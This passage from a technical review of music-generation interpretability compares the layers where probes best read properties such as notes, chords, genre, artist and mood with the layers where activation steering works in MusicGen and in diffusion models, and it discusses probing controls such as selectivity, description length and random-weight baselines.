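with semicolons separating the rows. The leading eigenvector is (1, 0), since both clips agree on the first number and disagree on the second. For a linear probe every gradient equals w, so the method returns the usual direction w/|w|.

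A recursive feature machine fits a probe, computes M, stretches the activations along M's leading directions and fits the probe again. Zhao and colleagues ran 15 rounds for each SynTheory class at each of the large MusicGen's 48 layers. To steer, they added the leading directions in many layers at once, either using only the layers with the highest probe scores or weighting every layer by its score. The table gives results for the highest-scoring layers. The CLAP score, which is 0.332 without steering, measures how well the music matches the text prompt. The Fréchet distance is measured from unsteered MusicGen output.

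| Layers steered | Target detected by a probe | CLAP | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39.8% | 0.309 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 67.8% | 0.291 | 0.157 |
| 12 | 88.2% | 0.263 | 0.225 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 0.225 | 0.347 |
| 24 | 96.7% | 0.158 | 0.555 |
| 48 | 96.4% | 0.155 | 0.599 |

Steering 24 layers instead of 12 improves control by less than nine points and more than doubles the Fréchet distance. Leaving out low-scoring layers is clearly useful, but the table cannot show that high-scoring layers are the right ones to steer, because every row adds layers in order of their probe scores. Twelve randomly chosen layers, steered at the same strength, might have done as well.

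For their main results, Zhao and colleagues weighted all the layers and steered at a random 30 per cent of time steps, which reduced the damage to quality. This method controlled some properties much better than others.

| Property | Chance | Linear probe, SynTheory clips | Recursive feature machine, SynTheory clips | Target detected after strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8.3% | 76.1% | 85.0% | 82.4% |
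| Chords | 25.0% | 83.4% | 98.4% | 34.4% |
| Intervals | 8.3% | 61.8% | 97.5% | 22.3% |
| Scales | 14.3% | 15.8% | 95.6% | 17.6% |
| Progressions | 5.3% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 11.4% |
| Time signature | 12.5% | 72.9% | 90.0% | 24.5% |

The recursive feature machine scores lowest on notes, yet notes are by far the easiest property to control. A flexible probe can read scales, but steering along one direction cannot produce them. C major and D Dorian contain the same seven notes, so the notes alone do not determine the mode. If the activations mostly encode which notes are present, no single direction can represent "Dorian", just as none can represent "minor" for triads. That would explain why the linear probe and the steering both stay near chance.

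Chords need another explanation, because the linear probe identifies them fairly well. The probe may have learned to recognise isolated, repeated chords and may not work on full pieces, where the harmony keeps changing. It would then give a poor direction for steering and be unreliable for evaluating the output.

The probes used to judge the results are separate from those used to steer, but both come from the same model and the same synthetic clips. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the sound itself. In a chromagram, the target note was the strongest pitch class in 66.5 per cent of clips with strong steering, 18.5 per cent with weak steering and 36.0 per cent with a text prompt alone. A separate chord recogniser found the target chord type in 35.0 per cent of strongly steered clips, against 26.4 per cent for prompting. These measurements confirm good control of notes and weak control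 of chords. The paper's headline improvement for notes, from 0.23 with the weakest steering to 0.82 with the strongest, is not a comparison with unsteered music.

The strongest note steering lowered the CLAP score only from 0.332 to 0.303. Key steering lowered it more. With probes trained on real music, the strongest key steering reached the target key in 61.9 per cent of cases, but the CLAP score fell to 0.247.

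The best layer for reading notes was layer 37 of 48, at a relative depth of 0.77. This agrees with the late peaks for pitch in Jukebox. Zhao and colleagues did not steer at layer 37 alone, so their results don't show whether it is also the best layer for changing notes.

### Choosing one layer for the direction

In *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025) followed the assumption about probe scores most directly. They trained linear probes for rock, classical, electronic and jazz on the small MusicGen's residual stream, found the layer with the best linear representation of genre, and added the probe's weights at that layer. They evaluated the results independently of the probes, using CLAP and 24 listeners. Musicians preferred the steered clips to prompted ones in 74 to 81 per cent of trials, and other listeners did in 60 to 73 per cent.

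The CLAP results were mixed. Steering from jazz to rock raised the rock score by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for prompting, but steering from electronic music to jazz lowered the jazz score by 0.04. Steering at the layer that the probes picked can therefore change genre in several cases. Joe and colleagues did not report steering at other layers, which might have worked better.

Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) did compare layers in *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, but without a probe. With the help of a language model, they wrote 100 prompts for fast music and 100 for slow music. At each layer, they subtracted one set's average activations from the other's to get a direction for tempo, and they did the same for bright and dark timbre. In MusicGen's melody version, text enters the same sequence as the audio, so they could read the activations at the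 end of the prompt. Their tempo directions therefore reflect how MusicGen represents a request for fast music, rather than the music it has received, as a probe trained on recordings would.

They tested each layer's direction on 50 neutral prompts. Directions from layers 10 to 18 changed the music most, and these directions also resembled one another. Facchiano and colleagues picked layer 16 for tempo and layer 10 for brightness. Software measured the effect from the sound, at a strength of 1.25:

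| Steering | Tempo (beats per minute) | Spectral centroid (average frequency of the sound) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134.5 | 1,799 |
| Slow | 85.9 | – |
| Fast | 176.0 | – |
| Dark | – | 1,077 |
| Bright | – | 2,161 |

Above a strength of about 1.5, sound quality deteriorated sharply.

Facchiano and colleagues call layers 10 to 18 mid-range. The melody version of MusicGen has 1.5 billion parameters, like the 48-layer medium version. If it also has 48 layers, layers 10 to 18 are at relative depths of 0.21 to 0.38, well before the middle. SynTheory probe scores generally kept rising until near the end of MusicGen, but the comparison is loose because those scores are averages over seven concepts and come from different versions of the model.

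In the final experiments, Facchiano and colleagues took a single direction from layer 16 or layer 10 and added it at every layer, which worked better than giving each layer its own direction. The results show where to get a good direction, but not at which layers adding it takes effect.

### Intermediate layers as sound

In *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models* (2024), Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues tried to hear what each layer contains. Their method, DecoderLens, skips the layers after a given layer and uses MusicGen's decoder to turn that layer's activations into sound. They applied it to all 24 layers of the small model, with 100 prompts for each of four instruments and six genres.

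An audio classifier ranked 527 labels for every clip. When only one label is correct, the score is

1 / log₂(rank + 1).

First place scores 1, third place 0.5 and 31st place 0.2. Most instruments and genres averaged between about 0.2 and 0.5, so even the clearest ones were often far from certain.

Instruments were about equally hard to recognise in layers 0 to 19 and became clearer only in layers 20 to 23. Scores for most genres changed little until the final layer, where they improved slightly. Electronic dance music scored high from the start and then declined, but this may be an artefact. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues heard distortion and disorder in the output of intermediate layers, and a classifier could easily misclassify such sounds as electronic music.

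Instruments appear late under DecoderLens, but earlier layers may still encode them. MusicGen's training fits the output map to the final layer only, and that layer's activations differ greatly from all the others. DecoderLens is in effect a probe that has not been fitted to the layer it reads. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a similar gap in a language model. For prompts about sequences, a trained nonlinear probe recovered the correct next token 91 per cent of the time at layer 5, while the model's own output map could not do so until layer 20.

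In a second experiment, Vélez Vásquez and colleagues swapped activations. While MusicGen generated guitar music, for example, they replaced the output of one component in one layer with its average output for piano prompts. They scored each swap by

log(odds of guitar before / odds after) + log(odds of piano after / odds before).

If the odds of guitar fall to a quarter and the odds of piano double, the score is log 4 + log 2 ≈ 2.1. Swaps in the feed-forward parts had much larger effects than swaps in the attention parts. In all three model sizes, the final layer gave the best results and the first layer generally gave the worst.

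Most of the effect came from removing the original sound, while the new instrument or genre seldom became much clearer. This weakens the case for the final layer, because any damage that makes a guitar unrecognisable lowers the odds of "guitar" and improves the score, and no later layers can correct a disturbance there. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect is damage. Singh and colleagues scored steering of the large model by whether the new sound appeared, and found that it worked least often near the last layers.

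The weak effect of attention swaps is consistent with SMITIN's results, because Vélez Vásquez and colleagues changed one component in one layer, while Koo and colleagues changed hundreds of heads across the whole network.

### The best layer for reading and the best for steering

None of these studies measured a probe curve and a steering curve for the same property in the same version of MusicGen.

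| Study | Best place to read the property | Best place to change the music |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Varies by head; layer 27 of 48 for emotion | Not tested by layer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Layer 37 of 48 for notes | Only groups of high-scoring layers tested |
| Joe and colleagues | Used to select the layer | No other layer reported |
| Facchiano and colleagues | No probe | Directions from layers 10–18 |
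| Vélez Vásquez and colleagues | Layers 20–23 of 24 for instruments, by ear of a classifier | Final layer |

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the best layers for probing and steering emotion, though in three language models that also accept sound and images rather than in music models. The best steering layer was at a relative depth of 0.48 to 0.74, while the best probing layer ranged from 0.29 to the last layer. In one 28-layer model, the emotion probe did best at the last layer, but adding a direction for joy there affected the generated text no more than adding a random direction.

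Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability of joy by 0.15, compared with 0.02 for the last layer, a factor of about seven. Wang and colleagues report a factor of 26, but that figure compares steering in four layers with steering in one. Even the effect at layer 18 was only borderline, with 30 prompts.

The two curves sometimes agree. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares them in speech networks. In one network, HuBERT, the probe for the speaker's age peaked at layer 13, and steering helped most at layer 12. In Whisper, a speech recogniser, the probe for the speaker's gender peaked at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. A probe curve can therefore be a reasonable place to start looking for a steering layer, but only testing several layers can confirm the choice.

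### Steering and the model's normal computation

Successful steering shows that MusicGen's later layers respond to a direction, but not that MusicGen normally relies on it. The added vector can be much larger than the variation in ordinary music, and it can contain other properties, such as loudness in the two-number example. A vector added near the output, as in Aria, can also directly raise the scores of certain codes.

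A more direct test would remove the direction v, scaled to length one, while MusicGen follows an ordinary prompt:

h̃ = h − (h · v)v.

If a prompt for fast music still produced fast music after that direction was removed at that layer, the model would not need it there. Koo, Zhao and Joe and their colleagues do not report this test. The activation swaps come closer because they replace what a component normally contributes, but they replace its whole output, not just the property of interest.

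Failed steering is equally ambiguous, because later layers can undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights to a language model at one layer had a measurable effect there that disappeared a few layers later. Adding them over a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. In MusicGen, the text prompt also re-enters at every layer through cross-attention, and the codes already generated influence the next ones. If drums have been playing for several seconds, the model is likely to continue them, however accurately a probe can detect them. A probe's label may also be too broad to specify what the music should become, as in Aria, where Silberschein and colleagues could read mode more accurately than key but steer it less precisely.

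## Diffusion models: ACE-Step, Stable Audio Open and the role of early layers

Jukebox, MusicGen and Aria all predict the next code or note. Many newer audio generators use diffusion instead, and the 12-model comparison by Kanatas and colleagues included none of them. Other studies have traced artist identity, instruments, vocals, genre and mood through the layers of diffusion networks, and several found the strongest effects in the first half.

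### Layers and denoising steps

A diffusion transformer reuses its layers at every denoising step, so Stable Audio Open, with 24 layers and 100 steps, could be probed at 2,400 combinations of layer and step. A layer's weights are the same at every step, but what it computes can depend on the step. In *Stable Audio 3*, for example, the step number sets a scale, a shift and a gate for the self-attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. A layer can therefore process noise differently from nearly finished music, and the best layer to probe may change from step to step.

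In cross-attention, if h holds the audio vectors and c the text vectors, a layer computes

Q = hW_Q, K = cW_K, V = cW_V,

h̃ = h + softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V · W_O,

where d is the length of a key vector. The queries Q come from the audio, while the keys K and values V come from the text. Each layer does this with its own matrices W, at every step. An early layer can thus contain a lot of information about the prompt simply because cross-attention has just copied it in.

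The final layer predicts the noise in the current input instead of the next code. From the predicted noise ε̂, the system can estimate the clean music:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.

(ACE-Step predicts a closely related quantity, the direction from the noise to the music.) When generation begins, the input is nearly all noise, so the final layer must mostly encode random numbers. "The output" could therefore mean the final layer at the first step, the final layer at the last step, or the finished sound.

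Researchers can probe a diffusion model in two ways. The first is to add a little noise to finished material and feed it in, which resembles the probing of Jukebox. *From Image to Video* (2025) describes this method for a video model, whose best features for every task lay at about two thirds of its depth. The second is to record activations while the model generates from a prompt, and take the labels from the prompt. The layer-wise music studies below use the second method, so their probes measure which layers information from the prompt has reached, more than how the network analyses music.

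### Artist identity in ACE-Step 1.5

ACE-Step 1.5 generates songs from user-supplied lyrics. An eight-layer encoder turns the lyrics into vectors, which a 24-layer diffusion transformer receives through cross-attention. Vohra and colleagues tested whether the model's activations reveal which artist's lyrics it was given. They collected 20 popular songs by each of 100 artists, 20 from each of five genres, and replaced any mention of an artist's own name with similar-sounding words. The model then generated three minutes of music for each song from the lyrics alone.

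A linear probe was trained at each point in the model to identify the artist from activations averaged over the words or over time. Each probe was trained on four fifths of the songs and tested on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth used for testing in each of five rounds.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.010 |
| Word counts | 0.085 |
| Word vectors entering the lyric encoder | 0.153 |
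| Lyric encoder, layer 5 | 0.361 |
| Lyric encoder, output | 0.344 |
| Keys and values in the diffusion transformer | 0.292 |
| Audio vectors before the first cross-attention | 0.010 |
| Audio vectors in the last layers | 0.10–0.14 |
| Generated sound | 0.109 |
| Original recordings | 0.449 |

Layer 5 is the sixth of the lyric encoder's eight layers (numbered 0 to 7), a relative depth of 0.75. Accuracy rises until layer 5 and then stays nearly level. With 2,000 songs, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the small drop from layer 5 to the output could be due to chance.

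### What the controls rule out

To check whether luck or overfitting could explain the held-out score, Vohra and colleagues ran a permutation test. They shuffled the artist labels, then retrained and retested the probe, 1,000 times. Probes trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.01, give or take 0.002, and the real score lay far outside their range (p < 0.001), which rules out both explanations. The test doesn't show which cue the probe uses, and a probe that only counted words could also pass.

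The word-count baseline addresses that cue by giving more weight to words that occur in few songs, but it reaches only a quarter of the lyric encoder's accuracy. The vectors entering the encoder, which come from the general language model Qwen3, are a stricter baseline. They score 0.153, and the encoder's layers slightly more than double that. Vohra and colleagues conclude that ACE-Step acquired the artist signal in its own training. But the Qwen3 vectors represent words one at a time, and averaging them discards the word order. Running the lyrics through all of Qwen3's layers would show whether a model trained only on text can identify the artists equally well.

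Genre is another possible explanation, since a probe on the lyric encoder names the genre correctly 76.4 per cent of the time. Genre alone would not get a probe very far, however. If it picked the genre at that rate and then guessed among the genre's 20 artists, it would score

0.764 / 20 ≈ 0.038.

The within-genre probes test this directly. Each one distinguishes 20 artists of the same genre, so knowing the genre doesn't help, and chance accuracy is 0.05. Average accuracy ranged from 0.338 for country to 0.585 for hip-hop. In hip-hop, word counts alone reached 0.403, which means much of the signal there is vocabulary. In the other genres, the lyric encoder scored more than twice as high as word counts.

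These probes rule out broad genre as an explanation, but not narrower styles, favourite subjects or the period in which an artist wrote. Memorisation could also explain the results, because Vohra and colleagues chose popular songs that were probably in ACE-Step's training data. Memorising each song separately would not help, since the probe is tested on songs that were not used to train it. Memorisation would help if training had given songs with the same singer similar lyric vectors. Testing the probe on songs released after the model would separate memorisation from the other explanations.

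### From the lyrics to the sound

The keys and values are linear maps of the lyric vectors, from 2,048 numbers to 1,024. A linear probe on the lyric vectors can recover anything that a linear probe on the keys and values can, so the drop from 0.344 to 0.292 is unsurprising.

The audio vectors start as pure noise, and probing accuracy is initially exactly at chance. It jumps in layers 0 and 1, as the lyrics enter. Accuracy is generally lower from layers 12 and 13 onwards, just past half depth, and it also declines gradually over the denoising steps.

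Averaging over time probably exaggerates this pattern. According to Gong and colleagues, the transformer works with 12.5 audio vectors a second, so a three-minute song has

180 × 12.5 = 2,250 vectors.

Averaging them reduces independent noise by a factor of √2,250, or about 47, but leaves anything that cross-attention adds to all of them unchanged. The average in layer 0 may therefore contain little besides the lyric signal. Later layers have to make each moment sound different, and artist information that varies over time could partly cancel out in the average.

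A second experiment shows that the average can be misleading. Vohra and colleagues also switched on ACE-Step's language model, which writes a caption and chooses a tempo and key from the lyrics. The average then includes the caption's vectors as well as those of the lyrics, and accuracy at the keys and values falls from 0.292 to 0.089. Accuracy for the generated sound hardly changes, from 0.109 to 0.101. Vohra and colleagues suggest that the average dilutes the lyrics with other text. The result for the sound supports this explanation, although the caption also carries a little artist information.

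The same uncertainty applies to the low scores in the last layers. The network may have discarded the artist information, turned it into a form that a linear probe can't read, or converted it into acoustic detail. Only an intervention could distinguish between these explanations, and Vohra and colleagues did not run one.

They tested the generated sound by turning each song into a vector with MuQ-MuLan, a network that matches music with text. The score was 0.109, well above chance but only about a quarter of the score for the original recordings. Within genres, it ranged from 0.128 for pop to 0.208 for rock, against a chance level of 0.05. A similar test with CLAP gave only 0.043 across all artists.

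MuQ-MuLan doesn't receive the lyrics as text, but the audio it receives includes them as vocals. Every song also lasts three minutes, so longer lyrics must be sung faster, and the pace alone could help identify an artist who writes long lyrics. Removing the vocals before the test would show whether the accompaniment also depends on which artist's lyrics are used. The similarity between 0.109 and the last layers' scores of 0.10 to 0.14 means little because the scores come from different kinds of vectors.

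### Swapping prompts one layer at a time

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models Through Activation Steering*, intervened in the diffusion models ACE-Step (first version), Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM2. They wrote up to 256 pairs of prompts per concept, such as two descriptions of the same folk song, one with a violin and one with a trumpet. The model generated music from the trumpet prompt, except that one layer received the keys and values from the violin prompt. Keys and values depend only on the text, so this is equivalent to giving that layer a different prompt.

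They compared the resulting music with the word "violin", using networks that match sound and text, and computed

impact = (s_layer − s_none) / (s_all − s_none).

Here s_layer is the similarity when one layer receives the violin prompt, s_none when no layer does, and s_all when every layer does. For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, in that order, would give the layer an impact of 0.5. In each model, two or three layers accounted for most of the effect, and they were largely the same ones for instruments, vocals, genre, mood and tempo.

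| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers with an average impact of at least 0.10 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 24 | 7 (0.29), 8 (0.49) | 0.29–0.33 |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12 (0.22), 13 (0.51), 14 (0.12) | 0.50–0.58 |
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 45 (0.33), 46 (0.15), 51 (0.36) | 0.70–0.80 |

The three models show the same pattern at different depths. The figure for AudioLDM2 is hard to compare with the others because the model is a U-Net, a network that compresses its input in the first half and expands it in the second. Layers 45 to 51 are in the second half.

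Steering experiments supported the result. Staniszewski and colleagues computed the average difference in cross-attention output between prompts with and without a concept, then added that difference during generation. In ACE-Step, adding it only in layers 7 and 8 worked better than adding it in all 24 layers when both versions changed the rest of the music equally. Adding it in the other 22 layers had little effect on the concept. Listeners judged whether the edits introduced the concept without spoiling the music, and preferred the two-layer version in 47 per cent of comparisons and the 24-layer version in 15 per cent.

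The patching identifies where the prompt influences the music, which may not be where the network represents the music. It covered only cross-attention. Melody and rhythm may depend more on self-attention. In *Melodia*, Yang, Li and colleagues probed attention maps in AudioLDM2 to develop a music-editing method that preserves both.

### Consistent differences and effective layers

Staniszewski and colleagues also tried AUSteer, a steering method that selects individual values in the cross-attention outputs. It favours values that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, when the prompt contains the concept. This resembles choosing where to steer by probe accuracy, with a probe that uses one value at a time. They compared AUSteer across all of ACE-Step's layers with a version restricted to layers 7 and 8, using a steering score that is higher when the music gains more of the concept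 for a given amount of other change.

| Concept | Layer with most of the selected numbers | Share in layers 7 and 8 | Steering score, all layers | Steering score, layers 7 and 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 22 (59.2%) | 2.4% | 0.049 | 0.102 |
| Mood | 14 (58.7%) | 12.0% | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| Violin | 22 (41.3%) | 16.3% | 0.032 | 0.104 |

For piano and violin, activations differ most consistently near the end of the network, but the layers that control the sound are a third of the way through. This would be expected if layers 7 and 8 determine whether the music has a piano. Every later layer would then receive audio vectors already changed by that step, so its activations would also differ reliably without having caused the piano. For tempo and guitar, the method placed about half or more of the selected numbers in layers 7 and 8, and steering all layers usually worked better for these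 two.

However, the all-layer and restricted versions differ in how many layers they change as well as which ones. Steering layer 22 alone would be a more direct test.

The artist probes point to a similar gap at the other end of the network. In ACE-Step 1.5, lyric information becomes readable in the audio vectors at layers 0 and 1. In the first version, giving either of the first two layers a different prompt had an impact below 0.04. These results are only loosely comparable, because they come from different versions and one concerns lyrics while the other concerns descriptions of the music. But they show how a layer could contain plenty of information from the text yet have little influence on the instruments.

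### Early layers in Stable Audio Open

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* describes linear probes that recovered clear directions for instruments, vocals and genre in the activations of Stable Audio Open's transformer. Adding a direction during generation raised the probe's score for that concept steadily as the strength increased, and generally changed that score more than the scores for other concepts. The effect was strongest at early layers.

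Most of this evidence comes from the probes, but tests with a separate audio-language model confirmed that steering could suppress a concept. The tests gave weaker evidence that steering could add one. Adding a concept seemed to work at moderate strengths in some settings, but very strong steering could damage the music.

This need not conflict with the patching result, in which layers 12 to 14 of the same model mattered most, because the two interventions differ. Swapping the prompt in layer 2 changes only what that layer takes from the text, and layers 12 to 14 still receive the original prompt. A direction added to the audio vectors at layer 2 stays in the residual stream, so it can still be present at layers 12 to 14. An early addition also passes through more layers that can amplify it. If the vectors grow longer with depth, as they often do in transformers, an addition of fixed length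 is also relatively larger near the start. Steering can therefore work well in early layers even if the model normally determines the instruments or genre in other layers.

A probe for mood in the newer Stable Audio 3 scored highest closer to the middle. In *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, Camporese wrote 50 pairs of happy and sad prompts in ten genres and trained a linear probe on each of the model's 24 layers. Accuracy peaked at 88.3 per cent at layer 11, the twelfth layer. Layers 4, 5, 7 and 10 scored between 83.3 and 86.7 per cent, and later layers scored lower but stayed above chance.

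The peak at layer 11 is less certain than it looks. All the published scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that they come from 60 clips. If so, the probe classified only three more clips correctly at layer 11 than at layer 4. Some prompts also contain the words "major key" or "minor key", so the probe could succeed by detecting those words rather than features of the music.

Camporese then steered the five best layers together. CLAP scores moved towards "happy" or "sad" as expected, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 between steering strength and score. The correlation was 0.95 for jazz but 0.30 for techno. Steering towards sadness also made the music slower and sparser, so the steering direction mixes mood with energy.

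### Bearing on the middle-layer claim

These results do not settle whether middle layers encode musical structure better than output layers, because none of the layer-wise experiments probed for keys, chords or cadences. Artist identity is not musical structure, and its high scores in early layers mainly reflect the lyrics entering the model there. Those scores still count against the broader claim that middle layers are best for every property. The mood probe gives that claim some support, but it used very few clips.

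The patching results show which layers control the output rather than what can be read from them, so they can't confirm a claim about probe scores. But they weaken the idea that the same depth is best in every model. The decisive layers are in the middle of Stable Audio Open, well before the middle in ACE-Step, and well after it in AudioLDM2.

The closest experiment on harmony, *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026), probes the output of Stable Audio Open's autoencoder rather than the transformer's layers. It reports that a small convolutional probe can read pitch classes from this compressed audio. During generation, the method uses the probe's error to steer the music towards chosen notes. The representation the transformer works on therefore already contains pitch information, as MusicGen's codec output does to a large extent. To find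 out what the layers add, researchers could feed in finished recordings with known chords and a little noise, and train the same probe on the autoencoder's output and on every layer at several noise levels.

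## What a probe score measures, and which controls the studies ran

A probe's accuracy depends on the activations, the probe, the labels and how the researcher splits the data into training and test sets. How accuracy changes across layers is evidence about the generator only if the last three cannot explain it. Researchers who study language models have developed several controls for this, but the music studies have used few of them.

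### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe has found something in the activations or has just learned the task itself. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

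selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout did not reliably raise it. Wei and colleagues' probes on SynTheory had 512 hidden units and used dropout, so they may well have had low selectivity too.

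Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input.

The same could happen with chords. In SynTheory, the chord clips contain 40 different sets of pitch classes. A control task could give each set a random one of the four chord qualities. Here are invented results for two layers:

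| Layer | Accuracy, real quality (invented) | Accuracy, random quality (invented) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 85% | 7 |
| 18 | 89% | 61% | 28 |

Layer 10 has the higher accuracy and layer 18 the higher selectivity. At layer 10, the probe could get most of its score by recognising each set of notes and looking up the answer. At layer 18 it is much worse at that, so it is probably using something that chords of the same quality have in common. Layer 10 may contain this shared feature too, because representing the individual notes very clearly also lowers a layer's selectivity.

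Control tasks need items that recur. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that they suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. Isolated chords recur like words, but the recordings in a dataset labelled by musical key are nearly all different. If each recording is assigned a random key, nothing the probe memorises will help with new recordings, so it will score at chance on them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks in roughly this looser way, as random labels for inputs. Such a test can rule out luck as the explanation for a probe's score, but it can't rule out shortcuts, and the same is true of the permutation test that Vohra and colleagues ran on ACE-Step.

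Grouping the inputs avoids this problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes' accuracy might come from an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One control assigns one random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. A music study could group songs by artist instead. If a probe can learn a random genre for each artist and then predict it for the artist's other songs, it could also be predicting real genres by recognising artists.

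Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity as a measure because it penalises memorising, which is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that activations can still contain the answer when the labels are random. An activation that identifies a word also determines that word's random tag.

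### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels. In one version, the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block:

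L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe trained on earlier blocks).

Here K is the number of classes and n₁ is the size of the first block, which the sender must transmit without a trained probe.

Take 1,000 clips with four chord qualities, sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Without a probe, each label costs two bits, or 2,000 bits in all. The other costs in this example are invented:

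| | First 100 labels | Next 300 | Last 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2 bits each | 0.5 bits each | 0.3 bits each | 530 bits |
| Layer B | 2 bits each | 1.2 bits each | 0.3 bits each | 740 bits |

The two probes do equally well by the last block, so their final scores might be identical. But the probe on layer A needed fewer examples to reach that performance, and its description is shorter.

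The best layer depends on the measure, even when the model, task and probe design are fixed. Probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo's first and second layers with nearly the same accuracy, and the order of the layers changed with the random seed used to train the probe. With one seed the scores were 97.48 and 97.31, and with another 97.38 and 97.48. The online code was shorter for the first layer (96,000 bits against 115,000), but with the same kind of probe, selectivity was higher for the second (7.9 against 5.6).

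Description length might be especially useful for music because labels are scarce. For example, Kanatas and colleagues found large losses in the final layers on small datasets, and the online code could show whether a shortage of training clips explains them.

### Untrained copies

An untrained copy has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3 per cent on part-of-speech tagging, only 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer.

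Random weights can work this well because they scramble the input without necessarily losing it. Jukebox shows how. Before its first layer, it replaces each of its 2,048 possible codes with a vector of 4,800 numbers. In an untrained copy these vectors are random, and with more numbers than codes they are practically certain to be linearly independent. Averaged over a clip, they give

average = Σ fₖ eₖ + constant,

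where eₖ is the vector for code k, fₖ is the share of the clip's codes that are k, and the constant comes from the position vectors. A linear map can recover every fₖ from this average. A linear probe on an untrained Jukebox could therefore start with a complete count of the codes in the clip, which might go a long way towards identifying an instrument or a genre.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared probes on a trained molecule generator and an untrained one. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the gap was at most 0.036 for every property. Training had clearly changed the generator, since only the trained version could produce useful molecules, but the probes could not detect what it had learned.

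*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same criticism of interpretability research in general. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "responses" to human emotions using a standard analysis. In the paper's own example, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the averaged activations of a randomised language model, BERT. The paper recommends comparing every result with a random network, and reports that doing so removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

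To interpret a layer curve, the comparison with a randomised model has to cover every layer. Voita and Titov found that description length was nearly the same across all layers of a randomised ELMo, while in the trained model it was longer for the second layer than for the first on most tasks. If a randomised MusicGen also gave a flat curve, the shape of the trained model's curve would come from training. If the randomised model's curve rose and fell like the trained model's, the shape would come from the architecture or the pooling.

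According to *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of language models and brain recordings, comparing a trained model with a random-weight one tests whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted probe. In music, the codec takes the tokenizer's place, and even an untrained transformer receives codes from a trained codec.

### Simple features and separate splits

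A baseline of simple features tests whether the activations add anything to an easy description of the input. Pimentel and colleagues express this as a gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the property, R the activations, c(R) a simplified version of them, and I the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. They compared BERT with word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. For grammatical relations between words, BERT supplied at most 12 per cent more information. Chroma features do a similar job in music, and on SynTheory's chords they left hardly any room for a gain.

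*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model has seen test questions in training. Because beating a weak baseline proves little, it requires both a control task with random labels and a comparison with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between seen and unseen questions. When probing for musical key, the second control would be a good chroma-based key detector rather than a raw spectrogram.

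The split between training and test sets determines which shortcuts a probe can use. If a genre dataset has several songs by each artist and the songs are split at random, a probe can identify the genre by recognising the singer or the sound of one recording studio, without detecting anything that the genre's songs share. Keeping all of an artist's songs in the same set prevents this.

Having the same artists in the training and test sets could also move the peak of a layer curve. In the masked models MusicFM and MuQ, probes identify singers best at layer 1 and genre best at layers 5 and 6. If a probe could infer genre by recognizing the singer, the early layers would seem to encode genre better than they do.

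In synthetic data, a researcher can also hold out whole families of instruments, to test whether a chord probe works across timbres.

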